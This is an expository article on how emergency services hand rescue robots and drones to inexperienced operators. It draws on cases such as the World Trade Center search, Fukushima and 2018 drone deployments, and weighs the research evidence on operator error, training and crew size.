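# Handing autonomous systems to untrained operators during emergencies

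## What happens when a new machine arrives in an emergency

Emergency services, companies and hospitals often first put robots, drones and artificial intelligence (AI) systems to serious use during a disaster. Sometimes the person at the controls has known the machine for only a few hours. In other cases an experienced crew arrives with the machine but does not know the building, the job or the organisation giving the orders. Researchers have studied these handovers since 2001, when robots searched a collapsed building for survivors for the first time on record.

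That search took place at the World Trade Center in New York after the attack of 11 September. The first members of the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a newly formed group of robot specialists, arrived that evening. The robots they sent into the rubble were mostly tracked vehicles the size of a shoebox, each with a camera and a cable, and a person drove them from a control box slightly larger than a laptop. None of the federal search teams on the site knew the technology, so CRASAR trained their search specialists in an evacuated building a few blocks away, where rescuers also stored equipment, ate and napped. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who led one of the crews, calls this training "hasty" in *Trial by Fire* (2004). The search specialists would carry in and drive a robot themselves only if a gap in the rubble looked too dangerous for civilians. Otherwise, CRASAR's own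 operators went onto the rubble with the teams.

An operator is the person who directs or supervises the machine during the emergency, whether or not they have been trained on it. A first-time operator has had no more than a few hours of training on that system. The search specialists in New York would have been first-time operators. Operating a machine often takes several people. At the World Trade Center, one person drove while another tugged the cable about once a minute to keep it from tangling. For drones close to damaged buildings, Murphy settled on a crew of a pilot, someone to study the pictures and a safety officer. This three-person crew has since become standard practice, according to the US National Science Foundation article *Robots to the rescue*.

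In teleoperation, a person controls each of a machine's movements from a distance. Every robot at the World Trade Center worked this way, partly because the rubble was too complicated for the sensors of the time and partly because rescuers did not trust a robot to act alone. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. A drone that maps a flooded town along a path computed by its software has a good deal of autonomy. Even then, a person supervises the flight and stands by in case of trouble, as Murphy points out in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*. Just-in-time training takes place shortly before the emergency work or during it.

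Murphy defines an off-normal event as a use of a robot that is itself an emergency, or in which the robot, the mission, the surroundings, the people involved or their working conditions differ from routine. Which of these differ can vary widely between robots in the same disaster. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, bomb-squad robots opened doors, went inside and looked around, as they routinely do for bomb squads, but a drone normally used to track vehicles in the desert inspected the reactor buildings.

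### Who is at the controls

Organisations have staffed these machines in three ways. Most often the machine arrives with its own expert crew. CRASAR works like this, and Murphy finds that most responders prefer it. In an interview for Emergency Management's *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*, she described the arrangement as "We'll drive and you tell us what to do." Volunteers train with the group beforehand and lend their time and equipment when called. At the Crandall Canyon mine collapse in Utah in 2007, a contractor operated a robot that the manufacturer had assembled to fit down a 22 cm borehole.

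An expert crew knows how to operate the machine, but other problems remain. The search teams in New York were responsible for the robot crews' safety, so they wanted operators who also had rescue experience, and those with no field experience stayed off the rubble pile. The rescuers did not know what to ask for, and many assumed that the robots were the much larger ones that bomb squads use. Murphy thinks this is one reason the teams probably underused the robots, although the main reason was that there were few chances to search the pile at all.

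Another arrangement is to train local staff on the spot. *Workshop Final Report* (Hager, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the record of a meeting on robots in epidemics, describes how TEPCO, which owns the Fukushima plant, insisted on training its own employees to use the robots. The training took a month, and Hager and colleagues write that people generally regard the decision, in hindsight, as a mistake. After that month, the employees were no longer first-time operators in the sense used above. Few emergencies allow a month for training. Hager and colleagues doubt that nurses would sit through even several days of robot training in ordinary times, let alone while working at capacity in a pandemic.

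Lastly, staff may turn to a machine that their organisation already owns but has rarely practised with. A robot may sit unused for years, and when the disaster comes nobody knows how to work it, even though having it on hand looks like the best preparation. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), Murphy recalls this happening at a couple of nuclear disasters.

Hager and colleagues wrote in 2020 that robot experts had operated the robots in every disaster except Fukushima. That is no longer accurate, at least for drones. When Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, fourteen agencies and institutions sent pilots who flew drones in their normal work. Their employers had also bought the machines earlier, but these pilots had kept practising.

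The table shows who was new to what in some of the best-known cases. An ROV is a remotely operated underwater vehicle, which a pilot on a ship controls through a cable.

| Disaster | Who operated the machine | What was new to them |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Crews from a university, robot makers and the US Navy | The site: hot steel rubble, with gaps mostly under a metre wide |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Experienced ROV crews | The job of shutting a blown-out well, and the equipment on it |
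| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO staff, after a month of training | The robots, and the state of the buildings |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | Drone pilots from public agencies and other institutions | The task force's temporary rules for handling data |
| Hurricanes of 2024 | Emergency responders | AI assessments of damage to buildings |

In three of these five cases the operator already knew the machine well, so these famous disasters are better evidence about experts in unusual conditions than about beginners.

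### Why sudden handovers recur

Disasters are rare, and any particular kind, such as a mine collapse, is even rarer. Agencies therefore find it hard to justify buying a robot and harder to keep anyone in practice on it. The technology also changes about as fast as smartphones do, so Murphy has suggested that agencies lease robots instead.

Hager and colleagues report that stockpiling robots for emergencies has not worked in the past, because the robots soon go out of date, no one maintains them and no one has trained on them. They see more promise in robots that people use every day. The Ebola outbreak prompted the development of robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light, and hospitals went on using them against ordinary hospital infections. When COVID-19 came, many hospitals already had the robots and staff who were used to them. Italian engineers instead published plans for a remotely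 driven robot that anyone could assemble from a robot vacuum cleaner and parts from a hardware store.

Institutions have also been slow to adopt robots. Rescuers have used small ground robots successfully in collapsed buildings since 2001, yet by 2014 no country had made them part of general practice. U.S. officials wanted standards first, and Murphy noted in 2025 that work on them was still under way. Hager and colleagues add that the federal emergency agency would not reimburse search teams for robots. The World Economic Forum's *Robots have demonstrated their crucial role in pandemics* (2020) reports that people had learned the same lessons at earlier disasters but forgot them as interest and funding faded.

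Responders' needs also become clear late, because responders often do not know what robots can do and so cannot say what they want, while roboticists do not know the responders' work. They meet when there is least time to sort this out. Murphy's rule of thumb is that a robot must be running within about 20 minutes, or its crew will not be invited to help at the next disaster.

### Robots in the COVID-19 pandemic

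The pandemic let researchers check how new these needs are on a much larger sample than any earlier disaster had provided. Murphy, Gandudi and Adams (2020), in *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response*, searched the press, social media and scientific literature every week from 27 March to 4 July 2020. From 262 reports they extracted 203 instances, each a particular robot in a particular use, excluding laboratory demonstrations and proposals. Public safety agencies accounted for 74 instances, mostly drones, and clinical care for 46. People teleoperated the robot in 105 instances, and it worked automatically in 74. In the other 24 it did part of the job automatically, as when someone wheels a disinfection robot into a room and leaves it to finish.

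Hager and colleagues report that only 13 of the 203 instances were for new missions. In all the others, robots that could do the job already existed. *Adoption of Robots for Disasters* (Murphy, Gandudi and colleagues, 2021) later sorted the same instances by the maturity of the technology and counted 150 existing robots in established uses, 27 modified robots and 26 new systems. Not all 26 new systems were for new missions. Some were copies of disinfection robots already on the market, which people built because the originals were expensive and slow to arrive.

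The pattern held over a full year of the pandemic. *An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19* (Murphy, Amin and colleagues, 2021) found 338 instances of robot use in 48 countries, and 78% of them were existing robots in known uses. Many new designs appeared early on, but the pace soon slowed.

Under pressure, organisations reached for what they or their peers already knew, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to wait for a crisis before trying a new use. Suitable robots already existed for 29 of the 30 kinds of use in the 2020 data, so the delay was mostly in supplying them, and perhaps in learning that they existed. Murphy and colleagues regard a new use during a disaster as effectively an experiment, since it needs extra supervision and is unlikely to reach enough places to matter. Some of these experiments were poor, including seven instances in which agencies used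 thermal cameras on robots to pick out infected people in public, when there was no evidence that the method worked.

The data are clearly biased because journalists prefer striking robots to dull ones and the searches used English keywords. The preference for striking robots would tend to inflate the share of new missions, so the true share may be even lower than 13 in 203. A more serious limitation is that the reports seldom describe how well a robot performed. Nobody counted first-time operators, either. If a hospital bought its first disinfection robot in April 2020, the data would list it as an existing robot in an established use, even if none of the staff had ever touched one. Handing a mature machine to someone new to it may well be the most common kind of handover.

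Murphy normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, because it can make things worse, but she made an exception at Crandall Canyon. The robot she brought was a new combination of parts that were all proven technology. The mine safety authority accepted it and turned down two robots of wholly new design.

### How often the human side fails

Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 disasters in ten countries from 2001 to 2013. In the interview with Emergency Management, she counted 13 terminal failures in these disasters, meaning that the robot did not complete its mission, and attributed about half of them to human error. The count excludes non-terminal failures, after which the mission succeeds late or less well.

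The exact figure varies by source. Murphy said 51% in the interview, but no whole number of events out of 13 gives that percentage. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Murphy, 2015), a set of slides, gives 50% and refers more broadly to human-robot interaction, beside an updated list of 44 disasters in 13 countries. It is unclear which sample the 50% describes. If it is the original 13 events, "about half" means six or seven, far too few to support fine distinctions. Experts also did most of the operating in those years, so the count doesn't measure how often beginners fail.

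Murphy attributes the error to the designer rather than the operators, because the interface did not show people what they needed to make a better decision. In the World Trade Center videotapes, for example, experienced operators spent about a tenth of their driving time adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera automatically corrected for brightness and cancelled the effect. They told the researchers that they were trying anything to get a better view.

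The response to Hurricane Ian suggests that interfaces are only part of the problem. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined the logs of 34 drone missions and found 51 human errors. None brought down an aircraft, but four missions failed, 27 delivered their data late or in poorer form, and only three were free of error. Sixteen errors were in handling the drone. The other 35 were in following procedures, such as naming files the way the task force wanted, even though every squad had practised the procedures within the past year, their leader had reviewed them at the start, and each mission came with a slip of paper showing the format.

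Those pilots knew their aircraft and had seen the rules before, but a first-time operator has only a few hours to learn everything. What should a designer build into a machine for such a person, what should its instructions and labels include, and how should the machine behave once that person is in charge of it?

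## How an emergency reduces what an operator can do

The drone pilots at Hurricane Ian were experienced, yet they made errors on almost every mission. Murphy had proposed an explanation for such mistakes three years earlier, in the 2019 paper that defines off-normal events. An emergency often makes the work harder, and it also wears down the people doing it, so a crew can fail at something it does well on an ordinary day.

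### Demands and capacity

Murphy's definition of an off-normal event names five things that can differ from routine, and each covers several kinds of change:

- the robot, which may be a replacement model or have an added sensor or updated software
- the mission, meaning either its purpose or the steps for carrying it out
- the robot's surroundings, such as a collapsed building in place of an intact one
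- the people, as when a newcomer joins, roles change, or an operator is ill or has not trained for the mission
- the people's working conditions, such as bitter cold, a gas mask or constant noise

An emergency is an abnormal situation that the responsible authority has declared time-critical, which includes a hurricane but not a hospital emergency room. A crew can face an emergency in which almost nothing is new. Murphy's slides *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments* describe drone flights after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 in which the robots, missions and surroundings were familiar, but the pilots were tired, slightly out of practice and worried about cost. According to the same slides, an established robot at Fukushima had a new mission, new surroundings and new working conditions, such as protective clothing, and its operators had jet lag.

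Operating the robot places three kinds of demand on a person's attention. Task demands come from the steps of the job, and they rise when a software update changes a step or when a pilot used to daylight must fly at night. Perceptual demands come from trying to understand a distant place through a camera, which often shows it from just above the ground or high overhead, on a screen that may leave out something important. Teamwork demands come from dealing with the robot and other people, such as an engineer who has never worked with the crew or officials looking over the pilot's shoulder.

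Teamwork may take more effort even when the work itself stays the same. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How do robots impact search and rescue teamwork* describes an experiment by Ranjana Mehta, a research colleague of Murphy's, and her co-worker Spenceley. They led mission commanders and safety officers to believe that their navigator was either a person or a robot, but kept the navigator's performance the same. Leaders who thought the navigator was a robot gave more time and attention to collaboration, but their teams did no better.

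An operator's capacity is the attention they have available to meet these demands. Lack of sleep, poor rest and worry about the disaster or the robot reduce it. People trying something new can usually sleep beforehand, choose a suitable place to work and take breaks when they want, but they can't in an emergency. Murphy therefore holds that an emergency always lowers capacity, even if nothing else changes.

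Murphy draws the model as two circles with arrows and gives no equation, but it amounts to a comparison. If T, P and W are the task, perceptual and teamwork demands and C is capacity, the operator can cope while

T + P + W ≤ C

Errors become more likely as the total approaches C, and Murphy expects them to increase once the total exceeds C. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison, with a rested operator's capacity set at 100.

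| Situation | T | P | W | Total demand | Capacity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine flight, rested pilot | 35 | 30 | 15 | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Same flight with a new sensor, rested pilot | 45 | 30 | 15 | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| Routine flight, exhausted pilot | 35 | 30 | 15 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Same flight with a new sensor, exhausted pilot | 45 | 30 | 15 | 90 | 70 | −20 |

The flight is the same in the first and third rows, but it is unsafe in the third only because the pilot's capacity has fallen from 100 to 70. The last row represents trying new things during an emergency, which Murphy's slides call the worst case.

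The people in Murphy's examples are mostly experts. First-time operators would presumably start with a higher T, because they have to think about controls that an expert uses by habit. They might have little or no margin even when rested.

The model is qualitative, and nobody has measured its quantities in a disaster. That makes it hard to prove wrong, since after any error one can say that demand must have exceeded capacity. The line between demand and capacity also shifts. Murphy's paper treats a pilot's rusty skills and a gas mask as things that are new, while the slides count rusty skills and protective gear as drains on capacity. Adding the demands into one total also hides which kind of attention each one uses. Murphy builds on the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which treats attention as several partly separate supplies, so that listening interferes less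 with looking than a second visual task would. This matters for rescue robots because most of the load is visual. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, notes that every assessment of these robots' interfaces has found the operator's vision overloaded.

### Searching the World Trade Center rubble

The rubble at the World Trade Center was new to the expert robot crews, and some of them were also new to rescue work. Between 11 and 21 September 2001, while there was still hope of finding survivors, search teams called the robots out eight times. The crews were able to use them on only four of those call-outs, in eight voids (gaps in the collapsed buildings). Robots remained at the site until 2 October, but after the search for survivors ended they mostly inspected the structure and checked for explosive gas.

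Murphy reports that three robot models went onto the pile. Two were Inuktun's shoebox-sized micro-Tracs and micro-VGTV, designed to inspect air ducts and pipes. The micro-VGTV could change shape, raising its front to climb. The third was the Solem, a faster, radio-controlled bomb-disposal robot weighing 15 kg. The robots routinely went 5 to 20 m into the rubble, whereas a search camera on a pole could see about 2 m. On average, a robot spent 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void, and the longest run lasted under 25 minutes. The robots found human remains but no survivors.

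The crew used the Solem only once, when a crane uncovered tunnels near Building 4 and the searchers had 20 minutes before the cranes had to start again. Seven minutes into the run, the radio link failed permanently. The crew tried to pull the robot out by its safety rope, but the rope broke and they never recovered it.

The operators could see little. The camera gave no sense of depth and showed nothing to either side, so a robot would often roll over something or catch on an obstacle just out of view. Loose paper filled most of the voids, and the robots sank into it. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. For about 9% of a run, the robot was either stuck on top of a piece of rubble or in the wrong shape for the ground. Grey dust covered everything, so operators looked for patches of colour, which might be a survivor who had shaken off the dust or was bleeding. Thermal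 cameras were no use because the hot rubble would have masked a person's body heat.

On the night of 18 September, a week into the response, a crew used a robot to search a hollow steel beam in the wreckage of the South Tower. The robot's camera showed three sets of remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Many members of the search teams watched the video repeatedly but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the head and the hand when they later reviewed the tapes.

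Murphy takes this as a sign that human eyesight, especially in tired people, may not be enough for search and rescue. Fatigue is a plausible cause, since the crews worked 12-hour shifts. Murphy also writes, citing Casper and Murphy's *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (2003), that robot operators at disasters get very little sleep, perhaps only three-hour naps. But the firefighters in Florida also had more time and no cranes waiting. Nobody compared tired and rested people watching the same pictures under the same conditions, so it is unknown how much fatigue contributed to the miss.

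The crew spent most of its 12-hour shift waiting and searched for only 13 minutes. Both of its robots broke down in the beam, and two members went back to the convention centre where the teams slept, four miles away, to get a spare for parts. Rescuers had walked away from robots that took too long to start, so crews kept theirs switched on while they waited and cut the time between a request and the first picture to under two minutes.

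Besides preventing tangles, the crew member who managed the cable or safety rope used it about nine times in a typical run to help the robot over an obstacle or work it deeper into the rubble. None of the robots could right itself after flipping, which put considerable pressure on the drivers. The Solem flipped once, and the crew righted it by pulling on the rope.

### How much a second person helps

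The cable alone would justify a crew of two for these robots, but Murphy makes the stronger claim that two people are also far better at the search itself. In the 2019 paper, Murphy writes that two responders using one robot to find a victim are nine times better than one. Murphy and Burke (2005) write in *Up from the Rubble* that two operators are nine times more likely to find a victim, and Murphy and colleagues describe a ninefold increase in performance in their handbook chapter.

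These statements mean different things. If pairs were nine times as likely to find the victim, lone operators must have succeeded in at most one search in nine, because pairs cannot succeed more than 100% of the time. If the odds were nine times as high, lone operators might have succeeded in half of their searches and pairs in 90%, which is less than twice as often. None of the three passages gives the number of participants or the lone operators' success rate.

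The 2019 paper and the handbook chapter also credit different sources for the figure. The paper cites Burke and Murphy's *Two heads are better than one* (2004), whose summary describes crews of two people with one robot. Operators who talked more with their teammates about the surroundings, the robot's position and the search strategy seemed to develop a shared understanding of the search. The handbook chapter cites a study of a 16-hour rescue drill in Miami, which followed five operators, too few to establish a ninefold difference.

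*Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar finding from 28 robot operators. Raters judged that operators who talked more with their teammates about the goals of the task understood the situation better, and these operators also found the victim more often. This evidence concerns how well pairs communicate and does not compare pairs with people working alone. Better understanding could also lead to more talk, since a crew that can see where its robot is has more to talk about. The ninefold figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many people to assign to a robot.

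A controlled experiment found a more modest benefit. For *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle* (2013), Matheson, Donmez and colleagues recruited 24 students at the University of Toronto who had never used the system. After 15 minutes of training and a practice mission, the students operated a simulated vehicle that detects chemical, radioactive and other hazards. Eight worked alone. The other 16 worked in pairs, with one person driving while the other handled the sensors and gave directions. They had to find a gas source in a tunnel network and three radiation sources in a cluttered school.

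The pairs finished both missions faster (p = 0.02 in the tunnels and 0.004 in the school), but collisions and errors did not differ significantly. In the school, a lone operator looked back and forth between the two screens about twice as often as both members of a pair combined, which suggests that splitting the job reduced the perceptual demand. Yet people in pairs did not report a lower workload.

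These students were all first-time operators, so the result applies more directly to beginners than the evidence from the World Trade Center does. But with only eight runs in each condition and typically about one collision per run, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in safety. It also did not test what happens when capacity falls, because the students faced no threat or disaster. Matheson and colleagues suggest that extra training might make up for the lack of a second person, but they did not test this.

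A second person may help more if both people can see the robot's view. Burke (2006), in *RSVP*, had 25 pairs of rescue workers search a rubble pile for mannequins, varying whether the two shared the robot's view and whether they were in the same place. The results suggest that sharing the view helped pairs find more mannequins, but the effect was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and differences between the two training sites complicate it. Being in the same place did not significantly change how many they found.

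The exhausted pilot in the table shows why a colleague might matter most in an emergency. Suppose the colleague takes over watching the pictures, which cuts P from 30 to 15, while talking to each other raises W from 15 to 20. Total demand falls from 80 to 70, which equals the pilot's capacity. If the two have never worked together, W might rise by 15 instead, and total demand would stay at 80.

### Kilauea and Hurricane Michael

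Two drone deployments in 2018 are Murphy's main evidence for the model. In May of that year CRASAR sent five pilots to the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, where they made 28 flights by day and 16 by night over six days to survey damage and help officials follow events. The pilots were proficient and had flown together in exercises, and three had worked at several disasters. The setting was the main thing that was new to them. They worked a few hundred metres from the volcano, in deafening noise, and often wore respirators against sulphur dioxide. They had arrived jet-lagged and drove about an hour and a half between the site and a rented house. On 14 May they worked for more than 12 hours, and on 17 and 18 May for more than 24.

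On the first night, a pilot had to use a new thermal camera on a drone they had not flown for over a month. The landing area was small and surrounded by power lines that were hard to see in the dark. A fault appeared on the first flight, and the crew landed the drone and fixed it. On the second flight, electromagnetic interference made the drone change direction at random. The pilot had to work harder to steer but completed the mission. According to Murphy, everything except the mission had changed in some way.

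Two nights later, the crew flew the same model of drone on a routine mapping mission. They were used to the work by then, but the drone failed to record its pictures correctly on the first two flights. The crew checked each step in more and more detail, and the third flight worked. Murphy presumes that the pilot or the data manager had made a mistake setting up the mapping software or transferring the data. The next day, a leftover altitude setting delayed another automatic flight. Murphy writes that in both cases the only change from the previous days was the crew's lack of sleep and rest.

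These two incidents come closest to the third row of the table, in which the work is the same and only the operator's capacity has fallen, but neither is a clear example. Murphy concedes that a software fault could have caused the mapping flights to fail, although the problem never came back. Those flights also took place the night before the longest stretch of work began, so that stretch cannot have caused the failures.

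During the response to Hurricane Michael in Florida that October, 11 pilots in six squads made 80 flights on 26 missions in four days. They worked at a steadier pace, from early morning until sundown, with only one mission at night. The pilots were expert with their drones, and each squad had flown together before. But five of the pilots had never flown with CRASAR's people, and only one of those five had flown after a disaster. Eight of the team slept on cots in an emergency centre about two hours' drive from the damage.

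Several squads labelled their data wrongly, and a data manager corrected it. Murphy thinks the squads may not have known the procedures well, and fatigue, excitement and the rush to finish before dark probably contributed heavily.

The other error was more dangerous. Two squads were mapping neighbouring areas, and one marked out a region that overlapped the other's. By chance, the squads' starting points put both drones in the overlap at the same time and altitude. The more experienced squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and broke off its mission. It was unclear whether the other squad ever noticed. Murphy attributes the incident to inexperience and to the unusual presence of another drone nearby.

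Murphy concludes from these cases that the physical and mental effects of an emergency may be the main source of human error. The evidence for this is thin. Of the five incidents, Murphy attributes only the two mapping problems at Kilauea to reduced capacity alone; the other three involved something new or unfamiliar. The paper's summary attributes the more notable errors at Kilauea to novel missions, but its account of the incidents describes the missions as routine, and the slides describe them as familiar. There is also no record of how often the same pilots make such mistakes when rested, so nobody can say how much the emergency added.

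### When the observer belongs to the crew

CRASAR flew the missions and also wrote the account of what went wrong. Much of the evidence on robots in disasters comes from participant observation, in which researchers study a group while working as members of it. At the World Trade Center, Murphy's team both operated robots and archived the recordings from all the crews.

The handbook chapter by Murphy and colleagues defends gathering evidence this way because more direct measurement may get in the operators' way during a disaster, which would be unreasonable and perhaps unethical. Operators may also fear surveillance and being held liable for any mistake. Simulation does not solve the problem, because no one has shown that it predicts how people and robots perform in a real disaster. The standard test course for rescue robots, for example, does not reproduce the conditions in which the human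 teams work. Burke and colleagues add that field studies with real rescue workers are the most valid, because they will use the robots.

This is a good argument for having such observers, as an outsider would probably not have been on the rubble pile at all. But their reports do not establish what caused an error. A crew member can report that everyone was exhausted, but cannot know whether the same crew would have made the mistake after a night's sleep. Fear of liability could also influence what members write about one another or their organisation, and blaming exhaustion is kinder to a crew than blaming carelessness. There is no sign that Murphy distorted the record, and she included a near collision that reflects badly on the team, but readers have no independent account of these incidents to compare with hers.

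Recordings help because other people can check them. In the training exercises that Burke and colleagues study, a researcher is present but does not take part. Two to four cameras film the robot's view, the operator's face and, where possible, the operator's hands and the robot from outside. Trained raters then code each remark by who spoke to whom, about what and for what purpose. At the World Trade Center, the police did not allow filming of the surroundings, and someone taped over the recordings from two runs on 12 September. The surviving tapes show what the operators could have seen, and so revealed the remains they missed, but they do not show how tired the operators were.

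### Reducing the load

Murphy's advice, which follows from the model, is to keep demands low and protect capacity. Crews should avoid new equipment and software updates during a disaster where they can, and bring as few newcomers as possible into an established squad. A warm-up area would let pilots practise rusty skills or try a new sensor before the mission, if there is time and space. Checklists, rehearsals and a ban on unnecessary conversation would also help, as would keeping spectators away from the pilot.

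Rules on rest are the obvious way to protect operators' capacity, but Murphy accepts that crews will sometimes have to break them. Losing a drone over a lava field matters little compared with getting people out safely. None of this advice has been tested in a controlled trial during a disaster, and in 2019 Murphy was still calling for research into which measures work.

Murphy favours giving the machine more autonomy to relieve exhausted operators, but only if crews also use it on ordinary days. Tired operators may not trust a function they use only in emergencies, and supervising it would add to their work when they have the least attention to spare.

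## Training local staff in hours or bringing expert crews

Practice makes a job less demanding, but an emergency leaves little time for it. An agency can use that time to train local staff, who know the site, to operate the machine, or it can bring in an expert crew that has to learn about the site.

### What a few hours of practice can do

Psychologists often use the power law of practice to describe how people speed up at a repeated task:

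T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(n) is the time a person takes on the nth attempt, T(1) is the time of the first attempt, and b sets how fast the person improves. If b is 0.3 and someone needs 10 minutes to drive a robot through a building the first time, they would need about 5 minutes on the tenth attempt and 2.5 minutes on the hundredth. The operator would halve their time over the first 65 minutes of driving, but halving it again would take almost five more hours.

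These early gains favour short training for the routine task, but n counts attempts at one task, and dealing with a fault is a different task. If a robot loses its radio link on one run in 200, an operator who has made 100 runs has a 61% chance of never having seen it happen. When the link does fail, that operator is dealing with the fault for the first time, however fast they have become on the usual route. They also have to work out what has gone wrong, which the formula doesn't include. Trainers can stage faults for practice, but only those they have thought of.

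Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, measured the early part of a learning curve. In a variable autonomy system, control can shift between operator and machine during a task. Twenty people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like building to find a trapped victim and come back. They could steer with a joystick or click on a map and let the robot drive itself there. Ten of them did all the switching between these modes themselves, while for the other ten the software could also switch when it detected that the robot was performing poorly.

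Training lasted 20 to 25 minutes. Before the real runs, each person had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, repeating it if they failed. They then drove the same mission five times. In every run, noise in the laser scanner disturbed the robot's navigation for 30 seconds. For another 30 seconds, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated shapes to simulate the interruptions of a real rescue.

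| Who could switch control | Average time, first run (standard deviation) | Average time, fifth run (standard deviation) | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 290.8 s (23.8) | 280.1 s (6.1) | 273 s |
| Operator or software | 291.5 s (12.8) | 281.6 s (5.2) | 272 s |

Both groups became about 3.5% faster, a small but statistically significant gain. The spread of times between operators shrank by more than half, which may matter more than average speed to an agency that has to hand a robot to whoever is on duty. Collisions were rare from the start and did not change significantly.

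Chiou and colleagues infer that performance had not levelled off by the end of the experiment, which lasted about an hour and a quarter, because the expert was still significantly faster than the participants on their fifth run. The expert was one of the experimenters and drove only once in each mode, so the expert's times only roughly indicate the best possible. Fitting the power law to the first and fifth runs gives a b of only about 0.02. At that rate, one group would match the expert after about 15 runs and the other after about 25, although extrapolating from two averages is unreliable. Improvement was probably slow partly because practice does not speed up the robot's own driving, which made up more than 70% of the time on average.

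The participants were new to the system, but Chiou and colleagues had told them about the sensor noise and the distracting task during training, so only the timing of these was unknown to them. The researchers acknowledge that the element of surprise was missing. The five runs also followed the same route, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering the building, which would not help a rescuer in a different one.

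Other remote-driving experiments suggest something similar. In one by Armstrong and co-workers, cited by Chiou and colleagues, people who drove a robot through a narrow gap improved significantly over an hour and were still getting better at the end. In another, the researchers gave people 20 minutes to get to know a search robot, followed by sample tasks. They conceded that this was too little but called it realistic, because a rescuer would train once and then rarely use the machine.

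Chiou and colleagues advise experimenters to train people in a standard order, introduce one idea at a time and, where possible, continue until performance is steady. The same advice would suit just-in-time training. A fixed half-hour of training doesn't ensure that everyone can drive the robot, but a test at the end at least shows the trainer who can, and the trainer can give it to that person first.

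Hospitals would find even just-in-time training difficult in a pandemic. Hager and colleagues still expect it to do more good than adding robots to ordinary vocational courses, provided designers make the robots quicker to learn to use. Until then, they would rather train the officials who buy and regulate robots, and teach roboticists how hospitals work.

### The donated robots at Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 left parts of the Fukushima Daiichi plant too radioactive for people to enter safely. The American company iRobot donated two PackBots, tracked robots that one person can carry, and two much larger Warriors. Armies used the PackBot mainly for bomb disposal and scouting. According to IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot sending Packbots and Warriors to Fukushima*, the special operations group of Japan's Self-Defense Forces requested the robots, and iRobot expected to train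 military personnel to drive them from a protected vehicle.

That plan changed, and the robots went to a team from TEPCO. In slides for a symposium in Tokyo that July, iRobot (2011) explained that its engineers had set out without knowing who would use the robots, how, or where. The only firm requirement at the start was to measure radiation. The engineers had no direct access to the site, and they had to train eight people with no experience of robots, across a language barrier, for missions that kept changing.

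In an article republished by eNews Park Forest, Kageharu Oikawa, the TEPCO manager who took the robots to Fukushima, recalled that the PackBot was the first robot he had encountered. He said iRobot's engineers had made a step-by-step video guide for the operators. The choice of trainees may not have helped. Tobe (2011) reported in *American Robots in Japan Highlight Nuclear Safety Myth* that TEPCO had picked senior employees, whom iRobot and another robot maker, QinetiQ, considered less suited to the work than people in their twenties who had grown up with video games.

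iRobot provided the machines on 17 March and began training on 24 March. Its spokesman told Rash (2011), in *Repurposed iRobot Military 'PackBots' Enter Damaged Japanese Nuclear Plant*, that the training took two weeks and that TEPCO then practised for a few days. On 17 April the PackBots entered the first reactor buildings. They opened doors, sent back pictures, and measured radiation, temperature and oxygen. Later that month they inspected the pipes of a cooling system in Reactor 1.

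### The operators' diaries

The record is much more detailed from late April because one of the drivers kept a blog, signed S.H. The driver worked for a TEPCO contractor and had been in the Reactor 4 building when the earthquake struck. The posts about robots disappeared that summer, but a journalist had saved a copy, and IEEE Spectrum published translated extracts in *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*.

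S.H. first mentions the robots on 26 April, nine days after the robots entered the reactors, and calls them a new task. The team then had three drivers, who knew the plant well but were new to the machine. They practised outdoors in an area of low radiation, wearing full protective clothing, which S.H. felt made it harder to think.

The drivers used a laptop and a PlayStation-style controller, which had one mode for driving the robot and another for moving its arm. On stairs, the driver had to shift the arm at the start and end of a climb to keep the robot from tipping over, which meant changing modes while the robot was unsteady. S.H. found a mechanical digger easier, since it has a separate lever for each movement and the driver can work several at once. The robot's camera showed only a narrow view. Changing a radio unit meant doing fine work through three or four layers of gloves.

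The stairs took the most practice. The robot had to climb them backwards and then turn around on a small landing. In May the officials in charge also wanted it to trail about 300 m of optical fibre, because they did not trust the radio link inside the buildings. The driver therefore had to keep the tracks off the fibre. On 9 May the team could manage the fibre but not yet the balance of the arm on a landing. Two days later, S.H. wrote that the final stair practice, in the less damaged Reactor 5 building, had gone pretty well.

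By then S.H. had driven a PackBot into Reactor 3, pushing rubble aside to get through. On 3 June S.H. drove one of the robots that found steam rising from the floor of Reactor 1, with a radiation level of up to 4 sieverts per hour. In little more than an hour, a person there would receive a dose that is often fatal. On the way out the robots could not climb a dusty slope, so the drivers gave them running starts and used their flippers to lift them off scraps of debris. By this time S.H.'s company had six operators, and the older ones were teaching three younger colleagues, who practised in a locker room where fallen clothes caught in the robots' tracks.

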